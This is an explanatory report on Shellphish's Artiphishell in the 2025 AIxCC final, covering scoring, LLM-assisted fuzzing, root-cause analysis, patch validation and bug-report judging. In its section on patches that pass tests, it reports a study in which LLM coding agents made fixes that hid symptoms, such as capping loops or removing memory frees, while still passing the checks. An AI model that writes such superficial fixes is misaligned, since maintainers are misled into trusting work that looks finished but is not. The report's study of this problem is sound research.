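# Shellphish in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

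## The rules of the final and where Shellphish placed

Shellphish is a hacking team of researchers and students from UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and Purdue University. Its program Artiphishell finished fifth of seven in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The US government agencies DARPA, which funds military research, and ARPA-H, which funds health research, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. They announced the result on 8 August at DEF CON 33, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Artiphishell scored 135.89 points, against 392.76 for the winner, Team Atlanta. The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and Shellphish received no prize money for the final.

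Shellphish began in 2005 as a hacking collective at UC Santa Barbara, and two computer science professors there, Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna, now guide it (UC Santa Barbara, *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round*, 2025). In 2016 its entry, Mechanical Phish, won third place and $750,000 in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine hacking tournament on custom-made software (DARPA, 2016). The AIxCC semifinal in August 2024 had about 40 entrants, and Shellphish was among the seven teams that would advance to the final and receive $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

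### How the final worked

Each finalist entered one cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities on its own. All seven systems used large language models (LLMs), AI models trained to predict text, which can also read and write code. The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, after three unscored practice rounds. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams had no access to their systems' cloud accounts from then until after the round. On the internet, the systems could reach only the organisers' servers, approved commercial LLMs and whatever they needed to build the software under test.

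The round lasted 142.7 hours, just under six days, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the competition based on the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Its authors include members of Team Atlanta and two other finalist teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA. None are from Shellphish, though Shellphish shared an internal white paper with them.

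During the round, the organisers sent every system the same 53 challenges, several at a time. Each challenge consisted of the source code of a real open-source project, the tools to build and run it, and a deadline. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLM use, and submissions sent after either budget ran out did not count. The projects were written in C and Java and varied widely in size. The image library libexif has about 16,000 lines of code, while Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, has 4.9 million.

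The organisers had put synthetic vulnerabilities, flaws they wrote for the competition, into many of these projects. They modelled most of them on past bugs but wrote them afresh so that an LLM could not recall the answer from its training data. A system could also score with a zero-day, a flaw that the organisers had not planted and that the software's maintainers did not know of or had not fixed.

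In the final, a flaw counted only if an input sent through one of the supplied harnesses caused a crash. A harness is a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the software, such as the routine that extracts text from a PDF file. Even a serious flaw earned no points if no harness could reach the code containing it. This definition of a flaw came from fuzzing, which uses harnesses to run a program on many generated inputs and see which make it fail. Fuzzers usually run with sanitizers, which halt the program when it does something unsafe, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Five of the 53 challenges came without a harness and carried no points, which left 48 scored challenges from 24 projects.

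Of those 48, 16 were full scans, in which the system had to search a whole code base. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system also received a specific change to the code and could score only with flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. An old flaw could qualify if, as in an example from DARPA's guide, a change of settings made the vulnerable code reachable. Eight of the scored challenges contained no planted flaw, so systems could earn discovery points there only by finding a zero-day.

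As the round went on, the organisers also sent the systems 13 bug reports to assess. The reports were in SARIF, a standard format for static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Eight described a real flaw and five did not, and each system could classify each report as correct or incorrect.

### How a system earned points

The scoring guide set out four kinds of submission:

- A proof of vulnerability (PoV), meaning an input that makes the program fail in a way the organisers can reproduce, earned 1 to 2 points.
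- A patch that removed a flaw and left the software working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct judgement of a SARIF report earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A bundle, a statement that a PoV, a patch or a SARIF report concern the same vulnerability, earned anything from −7 to +7 points.

For the first three, the range reflects time. A submission was worth its full value at the start of a challenge and half of it at the deadline, with a straight-line decline in between:

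value = full value × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch sent halfway through earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. The clock for judging a SARIF report started when the report arrived.

Patched code had to build, pass the project's functional tests and withstand every known input that triggered the same flaw, including inputs from the organisers and rival teams. A patch that stopped a team's own PoV could therefore fail because another team had found a different way to trigger the flaw. Trail of Bits, the security company that finished second, wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that it chose some PoVs to break other teams' patches. The guide also ruled out fixes that merely hide a problem. Its example is a program that releases the same memory twice, which a system might "repair" by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

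A system could gain or lose points by bundling work it had already done. A bundle that correctly paired a PoV with a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and linking the right SARIF report earned up to 3 more points. If any pairing in the bundle was wrong, the system lost the bundle's value instead.

Under these rules, a fully handled flaw scored far more than a discovery alone. A system that proved a flaw, patched it, correctly judged a SARIF report about it and bundled all three, with no delay, would earn 16 points: 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch, 1 for the judgement and 7 for the bundle. A PoV alone would earn at most 2. Because only eight valid SARIF reports went out, most flaws could earn at most 12 points. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for PoVs but finished sixth after a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches lost it most of its patch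 points.

The last element was the accuracy multiplier, which lowered a team's score on a challenge when many of its submissions there were wrong. If r is the share of correct submissions, the multiplier is

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that proves, patches and bundles one flaw as soon as a challenge opens earns 12 points for its three correct submissions. If it also sends three patches that fix nothing, r is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, and the system keeps 11.25 points, a loss of about 6%. If 40% of its submissions are correct, the loss is 13%. With nine useless patches, r falls to 0.25 and the score to about 8.2. A system that is right nine times in ten loses practically nothing. Systems could therefore guess occasionally with little loss, but a flood of bad submissions would lose them many points. The organisers applied the formula to each challenge separately, so a bad run on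 one did not affect the others.

A second PoV for the same flaw did not reduce a team's accuracy, but a second patch for the same flaw usually counted as an error. Teams therefore had to decide whether two crashes had the same cause before they submitted two fixes. lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls in *Two-year Recap* that the rule caused "a whole lot of headaches". A patch that built properly but failed the functional tests scored nothing. It carried no accuracy penalty, because developers routinely revise a fix after a failed test.

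The multiplier reduced the score of Theori, a company with staff in the US and South Korea, by 16.3 points. Theori would otherwise have finished second, but it placed third, 8.67 points behind Trail of Bits. Shellphish lost about 0.1 points, less than any other finalist.

### The final standings

Andrew Carney, who managed the programme at DARPA, presented the totals at the award ceremony. The figures below are from his slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

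| Place | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.76 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.35 |
| 3 | Theori | 210.68 |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.89 |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.59 |

Shellphish scored about a third as much as Team Atlanta, and finished about 18 points short of fourth place and 75 short of a prize. In its announcement, DARPA credited Team Atlanta with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but Carney's slides show a higher rate for Shellphish, 94.83% against Team Atlanta's 91.27%.

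The scores in the table are a poor measure of how good each team's techniques were. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the round, whereas Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped gaining points after the third and fourth, and Lacrosse's system broke down early when a central machine ran out of memory. A high score shows that a design worked, but a low one may come from weak methods, an outage or a poor choice of strategy, and the researchers often could not tell which from the surviving logs.

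### What the seven systems found together

The finalists found 54 of the organisers' known flaws and patched 43. Those counts haven't changed since August 2025, but the percentages have, because DARPA corrected the total number of flaws from 70 to 63. Carney used the earlier total at the ceremony, which gave 77% found and 61% patched, and press coverage such as The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) repeated the 77%. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the new shares as 86% found and 68% patched, but doesn't explain which seven flaws were dropped or why. The body of the same announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. It is a share of all 63, and the teams patched about 80% of the 54 they identified.

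Zhang and colleagues also count 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA calls all of them synthetic, but they say a few were real flaws the organisers came across while building the challenges. Carney's slides give 28 projects and the study gives 24, because the study leaves out the five challenges without harnesses.

DARPA compared the final's results with those of the 2024 semifinal, when the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The improvement is real, but the two events differed. The semifinal included the Linux kernel, which the organisers dropped for the final, and by lkmidas's account the semifinal's budgets were hundreds of times smaller. Older methods could also find many of the final's flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no LLM, on the relevant harnesses for up to six hours each and found 34 of the 63. However, they knew which harnesses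 led to a flaw, and their fuzzer did not have to manage dozens of challenges at once.

Counts of the real-world flaws have also changed, mostly because of timing. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. The software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the six C flaws in parallel. Reports to other maintainers were still going out, and according to Carney's slide, more information would follow. The later study lists 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched, with at least one found by each finalist.

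The highest figure, 27, comes from Helen Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, a May 2026 account of how the flaws reached the maintainers. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that hired the security firm Ada Logics to check each finding before anyone contacted a project. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, but not all of them were security flaws. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so they don't consider such a crash a vulnerability. Code changes after the competition had removed some issues, and Google's public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one that its project had yet to fix. Neither Woeste nor the study explains the difference between 25 and 27, though a stricter definition of a distinct vulnerability could account for it.

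## How Shellphish's system searched for vulnerabilities and what it found

Artiphishell has 53 components. Shellphish built its own platform to start each component when there is work for it and to pass results between components. A component that examines crashes, for example, starts only after a fuzzer produces one. Zhang and colleagues judged Artiphishell's technical coverage the broadest of the seven systems across the competition's four tasks, but they list a few more techniques for finding vulnerabilities for Team Atlanta than for Shellphish.

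Artiphishell ran fuzzers, using LLMs to improve their inputs and feedback. It also had LLM agents read the code, pick out suspicious places and write inputs to trigger failures there. Five of the seven finalists used both methods, while 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing to produce their proofs of vulnerability (PoVs).

Before the results came out, Trail of Bits grouped Artiphishell with the systems built on traditional security tools, based on public interviews with the teams. Shellphish's spending fits that description. It spent about $54,900 on cloud computing and only $2,900 on LLMs, or 6% of its LLM budget. Team Atlanta spent ten times as much on LLMs. According to Carney's slides, Shellphish's three most-used models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini.

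### Fuzzing with help from LLMs

A modern fuzzer tracks coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input causes to run. It makes small random changes to its inputs, keeps any that reach new code, and changes those further. This works well on programs that accept almost any data, but badly on programs that require something like a valid spreadsheet, because they reject most of the changed inputs at the first check.

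Good starting inputs, called seeds, get around part of this problem. Before the competition, Shellphish collected seeds from GitHub and ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system. Artiphishell matched them to harnesses by name and by the input format each harness accepted, so that a harness for images could start with real images. An LLM also read the harness code and created new seeds. Later in the search, an LLM picked out code that the fuzzer had not reached and tried to create inputs that would reach it. In both cases the LLM wrote a short Python script to generate the input. A script can calculate a length or a checksum exactly, whereas an LLM writing the raw data might get it wrong.

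Shellphish built a component called Grammar Guy to handle complex input formats. A grammar is a set of rules for constructing valid inputs. A grammar for web addresses might require a scheme such as "https", then a colon and two slashes, then a host name and an optional path. A fuzzer with this grammar can replace one whole path with another, while an ordinary fuzzer would change single characters and mostly produce invalid addresses.

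People usually write such grammars by hand. Grammar Guy instead works in a loop:

1. An LLM writes a first grammar for the harness.
2. The system generates inputs from the grammar and runs them.
3. Coverage data shows which code the inputs did not reach.
4. The LLM revises the grammar to reach more of it, and the loop starts again.

The grammars use the format of Nautilus, a grammar-based fuzzer that Cornelius Aschermann and colleagues published in 2019. Trail of Bits, a rival that had not seen Shellphish's code, guessed that Grammar Guy helped with web addresses, database queries and binary network protocols, and greatly increased the number of bugs found. Trail of Bits also thought that Grammar Guy used a sizeable part of the LLM budget. Shellphish spent only a small fraction of that budget, though Grammar Guy may have accounted for much of the spending. Nobody has published a measurement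 of how many flaws Grammar Guy found in the final. Because each system ran many methods at once, Zhang and colleagues could rarely trace a finding to a single method.

Coverage can also miss differences between inputs that run the same lines of code but leave the program in different states. Suppose a program fails only when a counter reaches 1,000. An input that raises the counter to 900 is close to triggering the failure, but an ordinary fuzzer may rate it no higher than one that raises it to 500. IJON, a method that Aschermann and colleagues published in 2020, uses short annotations in the source code to make the fuzzer treat a change in a chosen value as progress. In the original method, a human expert adds the annotations. Artiphishell had an LLM write them, and no other finalist used this technique.

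For Java, Shellphish loosened the conditions under which its sanitizers raise an alarm. Team Atlanta also modified its Java sanitizers. Many flaws in C corrupt memory, which a sanitizer can detect directly. Java prevents most memory corruption, so its security flaws more often involve a legitimate operation that an attacker can misuse, such as opening a file or running a command. Java sanitizers check for dangerous uses of these operations. An alarm from a looser sanitizer was only a lead, because the organisers still had to reproduce the failure with their own tools.

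The remaining additions were more conventional. Artiphishell extracted lists of keywords from the code for its fuzzers to insert into inputs, and for C programs it ran a second fuzzer, AFL++, alongside the standard one. The fuzzers shared useful inputs. Artiphishell had no additional fuzzer for Java. It also lacked two techniques that Team Atlanta used: directed fuzzing, which steers the search towards a chosen place in the code, and concolic execution, which solves the conditions along a path as equations to find an input that meets them.

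### Having LLM agents read the code

The other route began with a list of places that might contain a flaw. Artiphishell built the list from several sources, including LLMs that read the code and two static-analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for risky patterns. It also used an entropy score, a measure of unpredictability. In a delta scan, it could focus on the changed code, and when a SARIF report arrived, it could add the reported location to the list.

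These sources produce far more candidates than a system can investigate, and many are false alarms. Artiphishell ranked the candidates by combining the scores from each source, giving some sources more weight than others. A function that several sources had flagged could therefore rank above one that only one had flagged. Artiphishell calculated the ranking without an LLM, whereas Team Atlanta and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used one to choose among candidates.

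Two LLM agents then tried to turn the leading candidates into PoVs. One looked for an input that would make the program run the suspicious code, and the other tried to change such an input so that the code failed. Reaching a function deep inside a PDF reader, for example, requires knowledge of the file format and the chain of calls that leads to the function, while triggering the flaw requires knowledge of what the function does wrong. The agents could consult the source code, the call path, coverage data, program logs, a debugger and descriptions of common types of weakness. When an attempt failed, they used the result in the next one.

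The agents and fuzzers also shared their results. The fuzzers received the agents' inputs even when those inputs had not caused a crash, because an input that almost works can be an excellent seed. Coverage data from the fuzzers showed the agents which code had not yet been reached. If a fuzzer reached a suspicious function without triggering the flaw, the second agent could start from that input. Only Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish built links in both directions.

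### What Artiphishell found

Artiphishell earned 47.94 points for PoVs, ranking sixth among the seven teams. Zhang and colleagues counted 31 PoVs from Shellphish, excluding duplicates, of which 28 (90.3%) were correct. The organisers accepted only one PoV per vulnerability as correct, so Artiphishell proved 28 different vulnerabilities.

In the table below, the total points come from Carney's slides and exclude accuracy penalties, while the C and Java points come from Zhang and colleagues and include them. The number of flaws is calculated from each team's PoV count and accuracy.

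| Team | Flaws proved | PoV points | Points per flaw | C | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 79.71 | 1.85 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 52.49 | 1.87 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | 34 | 58.12 | 1.71 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 54.81 | 1.96 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 47.94 | 1.71 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 70.37 | 1.72 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
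| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Three teams proved 28 flaws each, and Shellphish earned the fewest points of the three because its PoVs came later. A PoV lost half its value by the deadline, so Shellphish's average of 1.71 points out of 2 means that Artiphishell typically submitted after 29% of the time had passed, or about an hour and three quarters into a six-hour delta scan and three and a half hours into a twelve-hour full scan. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain typically submitted after 4%. All the teams designed their systems to submit new PoVs as soon as possible, so Shellphish did not choose to wait. It lost about 8 points to the delay, since 28 immediate PoVs would have earned 56. It lost more by missing flaws, since Team Atlanta proved 15 more and scored almost 32 points more.

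Shellphish came third for PoVs in C but sixth in Java. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores a better guide to the quality of a team's techniques, because the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws early, when most systems were still running. They kept releasing C flaws until the end of the round, by which time several rivals' systems had stopped, and this partly explains Shellphish's higher place in C.

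Low spending on LLMs can't fully explain Shellphish's weak Java result. Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which did best in Java, each spent about four times as much on LLMs as Shellphish, but 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 and also beat Shellphish in Java.

Of the 28 flaws Artiphishell proved, 16 to 19 must have been in C and the other 9 to 12 in Java. No PoV earned more than 2 points, so the system needed at least 16 flaws to score its 31.4 points in C and at least 9 to score its 16.5 points in Java.

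Those 28 probably include zero-days. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025) reported that its own system's total of 28 included six zero-days, and the method used to count Shellphish's 28 gives the same total for that system. Every finalist found at least one zero-day, so if Shellphish's count also includes them, Artiphishell found at most 27 of the 63 known flaws.

Of the study's 25 zero-days, 15 were in Java and 10 in C. Most of the Java ones made a program run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply. The C ones included arithmetic overflows and memory errors in projects such as curl, a tool for transferring data, and Wireshark. According to Carney's slides, Team Atlanta found the most real-world flaws of any team, and Theori found the most in Java.

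At least ten of the flaws that Artiphishell missed were hard for nearly every system to find. Nine of the 63 were not found by any system, and only Trail of Bits found the flaw in dav1d, a video decoder. That flaw was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Detecting it required a different sanitizer from the usual one for memory errors.

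Two of the nine vulnerabilities that nobody found were in curl. To trigger them, an input had to pass through encryption or similar transformations, and LLMs repeatedly made mistakes in the calculations. A human reader might not have found these flaws especially obscure, since Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that the flaws planted in his project were all rather straightforward and not deeply hidden.

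Four more were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. One of its harnesses could reach six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. The easiest one to trigger kept stopping the program before a fuzzer could reach the others, and hangs are hard to tell apart because they leave no distinctive crash report. A system could have patched that flaw in its own copy of the program and continued the search, but none tried.

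These ten account for less than a third of Artiphishell's misses. Other teams found at least 25 more known flaws that it did not.

### How it compares with plain fuzzing

Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 known flaws in a test by Zhang and colleagues. They used a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system, which runs many copies in parallel and shares useful inputs between them. They gave each harness 16 processor cores, ran the test three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

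The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 C flaws but only four of the 23 Java flaws. Java inputs had to satisfy more complicated rules, and the standard seeds for the Java projects were poorer. Many of the Java flaws also caused hangs or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Twelve of the C flaws were in Wireshark, and the organisers had made most of these easy to find because they wanted those challenges to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes.

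Artiphishell did much worse than plain fuzzing on C code. It proved at most 19 C flaws, so it missed at least 11 that the fuzzer found. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of its misses to a configuration error and to a design too complex to be reliable. In Java, it proved at least nine flaws, while the fuzzer found four, although some of the nine may be zero-days, which the fuzzing test did not measure.

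An advantage in Java would fit the finalists' combined results. Together they found 22 known flaws that plain fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the code change gave an LLM a small area to examine. Others required an input to follow a complex file format or to survive a step such as decompression. Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs for most of this advantage over plain fuzzing, because most of the systems showed it but only a few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, for example, added only LLM-based methods to ordinary parallel fuzzing and still found several of the 22.

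The comparison in C favors the laboratory fuzzer over Artiphishell, because the fuzzer had several advantages that no finalist had. It ran only on the harnesses that led to a flaw, whereas a finalist had to divide its computers among 301 harnesses, 47 of them for Wireshark. A finalist also had to build each project unaided, and Wireshark's compiled harnesses took up more than 20 gigabytes, enough to fill the disks of some systems. PDFBox, which held nine of the 23 Java flaws, downloaded its own copy of the standard Java fuzzer and so bypassed the tools the teams had prepared. The laboratory fuzzer had three chances at each flaw, and the researchers did not deduct points for slow results. The 34 flaws it found therefore indicate how many flaws fuzzing could find, and a complete system using the same fuzzer in the final would probably have found fewer.

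A fairer test would run Artiphishell and the plain fuzzer on the same harnesses with the same computing power. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any team's system, and doing so would take considerable work. Shellphish has released Artiphishell's code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on competition cloud infrastructure that no longer exists.

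## How the system patched flaws, judged reports and linked its findings

Artiphishell tried to repair a flaw only after it had a PoV for it. The PoV gave it a crash to analyse and a way to test each attempted repair. Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also let their systems patch suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger. Artiphishell's patches were few and late, but all of them passed the organisers' tests.

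### Finding the cause and writing a fix

A program often crashes somewhere other than in the code that needs repair. For example, one function may miscalculate the size of a block of memory, but the program crashes only when another function writes past the end of the block. Adding a check to the second function stops that crash, but any other code that relies on the wrong size is still exposed.

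Artiphishell looked for the root cause before it wrote a patch. Four finalists, including Shellphish, gave this job to a separate LLM agent, but only Shellphish added a second component that worked without an LLM. This component ranked the likely causes by a weighted vote based on evidence from several tools. According to Zhang and colleagues, the evidence included warnings from static-analysis tools, the chain of function calls in progress at the crash, and conditions that the fuzzers' runs had revealed. Artiphishell also used AURORA, a method that Tim Blazytko and colleagues published in 2020, which looks for what separates inputs that crash a program from similar inputs that don't.

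Two patching components then worked on the flaw. One was a full LLM agent with separate roles for triage, programming and criticism. It could search the code, use a debugger and try again after a failure. In the other, program analysis selected the relevant code and an LLM wrote a minimal patch in a single step. This single step costs little to run and has few parts that can break, but the LLM can't look for information it lacks. Both Claude and GPT models wrote patches, with varying settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

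Artiphishell ran several patch writers and ranked all the candidate patches they produced. Team Atlanta also ran several, but stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. An LLM patcher from Artiphishell is available separately as Shellphish's *PatcherY* (2025), which the team describes as the successor to Patcherex, an earlier tool for patching compiled programs.

### Testing the patches and choosing which to send

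Each candidate had to pass a series of checks:

1. The patched program had to build. Artiphishell kept parts of earlier builds to save time, since a project as large as Wireshark took about eight minutes to build.
2. The system replayed up to 20 PoVs for the flaw, none of which could still cause a crash.
3. It ran the project's own functional tests.
4. An LLM assessed whether the patch repaired the flaw or was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to cause side effects.
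5. The system fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, in search of an input that still got through.

Artiphishell fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. Only one other team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, fuzzed patched programs, and it did so for 25 seconds and only for patches without a PoV. The step suited the rules well because the organisers tested every patch against rivals' PoVs, which Artiphishell could not see, and fuzzing gave it some chance of finding a similar input first.

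Before sending any patches, Artiphishell looked for the smallest set of passing patches that covered all its known PoVs, and it recalculated the set whenever a new PoV arrived. For example, if one patch stops only crash A, a second stops A and B, and a third stops only C, the second and third are enough to stop all three crashes. Sending the first as well would probably count as an error.

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug made similar calculations but submitted the chosen patches immediately. Artiphishell waited at least 60 minutes. More crashes and candidate patches could appear in that time, so the system was less likely to submit a patch that a better one would soon replace.

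### What the patches scored

Artiphishell earned 54.31 points for patches, fifth among the seven teams. After penalties, 40.5 of those points came from C and 13.8 from Java. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 patches from Shellphish, all correct. They fixed at least 11 flaws, since one patch can repair several. Under the scoring rules, the points for each language mean that seven or eight of the patches were in C and three or four in Java.

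The patch points below come from Carney's slides and exclude penalties. The numbers of correct and wrong patches are calculated from the later study's counts and accuracy rates.

| Team | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Patch points | Points per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 31 | 6 | 171.10 | 5.52 |
| Theori | 20 | 43 | 110.34 | 5.52 |
| Trail of Bits | 19 | 5 | 101.21 | 5.33 |
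| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 14 | 46 | 77.60 | 5.54 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 0 | 54.31 | 4.94 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 3 | 1 | 14.22 | 4.74 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2 | 5.43 | 5.43 |

At the award ceremony, DARPA gave Shellphish an informal award, "The Doctor is In", for a passing patch rate above 95%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect record of 11 correct patches out of 11 partly to strict filtering, such as the five minutes of fuzzing, and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch. Eleven patches are also a small sample. A system whose patches were right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about 9% of the time.

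Sources differ on Shellphish's accuracy across all four kinds of submission. The 94.83% on Carney's slides, the highest of the seven teams, matches 55 correct submissions out of 58. The later study also implies 55 correct submissions, but out of 61, or 90%. On the same basis, Team Atlanta's accuracy is 93%, which would put it first.

### What caution cost and what it gained

A patch lost half its value over the length of a challenge. An hour's wait took half a point off a 6-point patch in a six-hour delta scan, and a quarter of a point in a twelve-hour full scan. The bonus for bundling the patch with its PoV fell by half as many points. An hour's wait on every patch would have lowered Shellphish's score by between 3.6 and 7.3 points across its 11 patches and seven bundles, depending on how many were in delta scans.

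The points per patch suggest a similar loss. Artiphishell's average patch arrived after about 35% of the time had passed, compared with 15% to 22% for the four teams that finished above it. If its patches had arrived as early as Team Atlanta's, it would have earned about 6 more patch points. Carney put the finalists' average time to patch at 45 minutes, which is less than Artiphishell's minimum wait alone.

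These losses were too small to change Shellphish's place, because the fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, finished almost 18 points ahead. The shortage of patches mattered much more. Artiphishell had proved 28 flaws, but as many as 17 of them had no scoring patch. Each additional flaw it patched and bundled at its average speed would have added about 8 points, so three more would have moved Shellphish into fourth place.

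Nobody has published how many good patches Artiphishell's checks rejected. Some flaws may have gone unpatched because neither patch writer could repair them, or because part of the system had failed. Refusing to patch without a PoV probably had little effect by comparison, since Artiphishell already had PoVs for many flaws that it did not patch. Patches without a PoV did sometimes work for others, though. Carney's slides list 11 patched real-world flaws in Java, three of them without a PoV.

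The scoring formula gave Shellphish little reason to be so strict. A team whose accuracy on a challenge falls from 95% to 70% loses less than 1% of its score there. Shellphish would have lost only about 1 point by making about 20 more errors, spread evenly over its challenges, while one more correct patch would have earned at least 3.

The same reasoning applies to a single doubtful patch. Suppose a system has earned 12 points on a challenge with three correct submissions and has an uncertain patch for another flaw. Submitting the patch would lose the system about 0.05 points if it fails and gain it 3 points if it works, even at the deadline. Submitting it therefore raises the expected score if the patch has a 2% chance of being right.

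A moderately bolder system could earn more points, as Trail of Bits did. That team also proved 28 flaws, and it sent 19 correct patches and five wrong ones. It lost 0.6 points in total for inaccuracy, while its patches earned 47 points more than Shellphish's.

Theori sent two wrong patches for every right one and lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier, yet it finished 75 points ahead of Shellphish. Risk-taking only partly explains the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong patches from Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because parallel patch writers sent overlapping fixes without enough checks for duplicates. O2 Lab, the research group behind All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, described a bug that overwrote working PoVs with failing ones and led its system to submit many false PoVs.

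Shellphish's caution did protect it against accidents of this kind. If it had lost 7.2% of its score, as Theori did, it would have finished almost 10 points lower. A limit on the number of patches per challenge could have given much of the same protection while letting more patches through.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Outside a competition, someone has to read each wrong patch, and the formula barely reflects that work. DARPA's scoring guide says that the multiplier is meant to discourage submissions with negative value to users. Shellphish did very well by that standard. It submitted 11 patches that passed every test, while a maintainer who received all of Theori's patches would have had to reject about two thirds of them.

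However, automatic tests can't establish whether a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two simpler patching agents. MultiRetrieval is a small agent that searches the code and writes fixes without a separate search for the root cause, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. The researchers ran each agent three times on each of the 63 known flaws, giving it a working PoV and the crash report. Two independent reviewers then examined every patch that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests.

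The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). Reviewing all 110 took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch.

Many of the rejected patches hid a symptom. When a loop never ended, the agents often capped the number of repetitions and left the faulty logic in place. Other patches were incomplete. In PDFBox, one made the program's XML reader safer but left out a critical security setting. In systemd, which manages services on Linux, one removed an instruction that released memory, so the program no longer crashed but slowly leaked memory.

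The hardest patch errors to catch were those that changed what the software did. A patch to libavif, an image library, stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A patch to Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked that they were safe. The functional tests covered neither case.

Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. According to the study, newer models were much better at repairing code by early 2026. The finalists' systems had also fixed 16 flaws that the two agents failed to fix. In several of those cases, the agents' patches passed the tests but changed the program's behaviour.

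These results support Shellphish's decision to add an LLM check and fuzzing to the usual tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tested patches with several PoVs, fuzzed the patched code, or had an LLM review failed attempts. O2 Lab, drawing on its own experience, also called for stronger validation than PoVs and functional tests. But neither of Shellphish's extra checks would reliably catch wrong colours at the edge of a picture, because fuzzing detects crashes and an LLM that judges a patch can make the same mistake as the LLM that wrote it.

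### Judging bug reports

Shellphish was much less cautious with the SARIF reports. A report was correct only if the flaw it described existed at the location it gave. For example, a report of a buffer overflow in a function that had none was incorrect.

Artiphishell gave the report and the code to an LLM agent and submitted the agent's verdict, whether or not Artiphishell had a PoV for the flaw. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits submitted a verdict only when a report matched one of their PoVs. Matching could confirm a real flaw but not show that a report was false, and five of the 13 reports were false. Trail of Bits judged one report. Team Atlanta judged eight and got two wrong because it matched PoVs to false reports.

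Artiphishell judged nine of the 13 reports correctly and earned 8.47 points, the second-highest score. Its verdicts were quick, averaging 0.94 points out of 1 for each correct one. 42-b3yond-6ug came first with ten correct verdicts and 9.80 points. Its system also relied on an LLM, but used its PoVs when the LLM's answer was uncertain.

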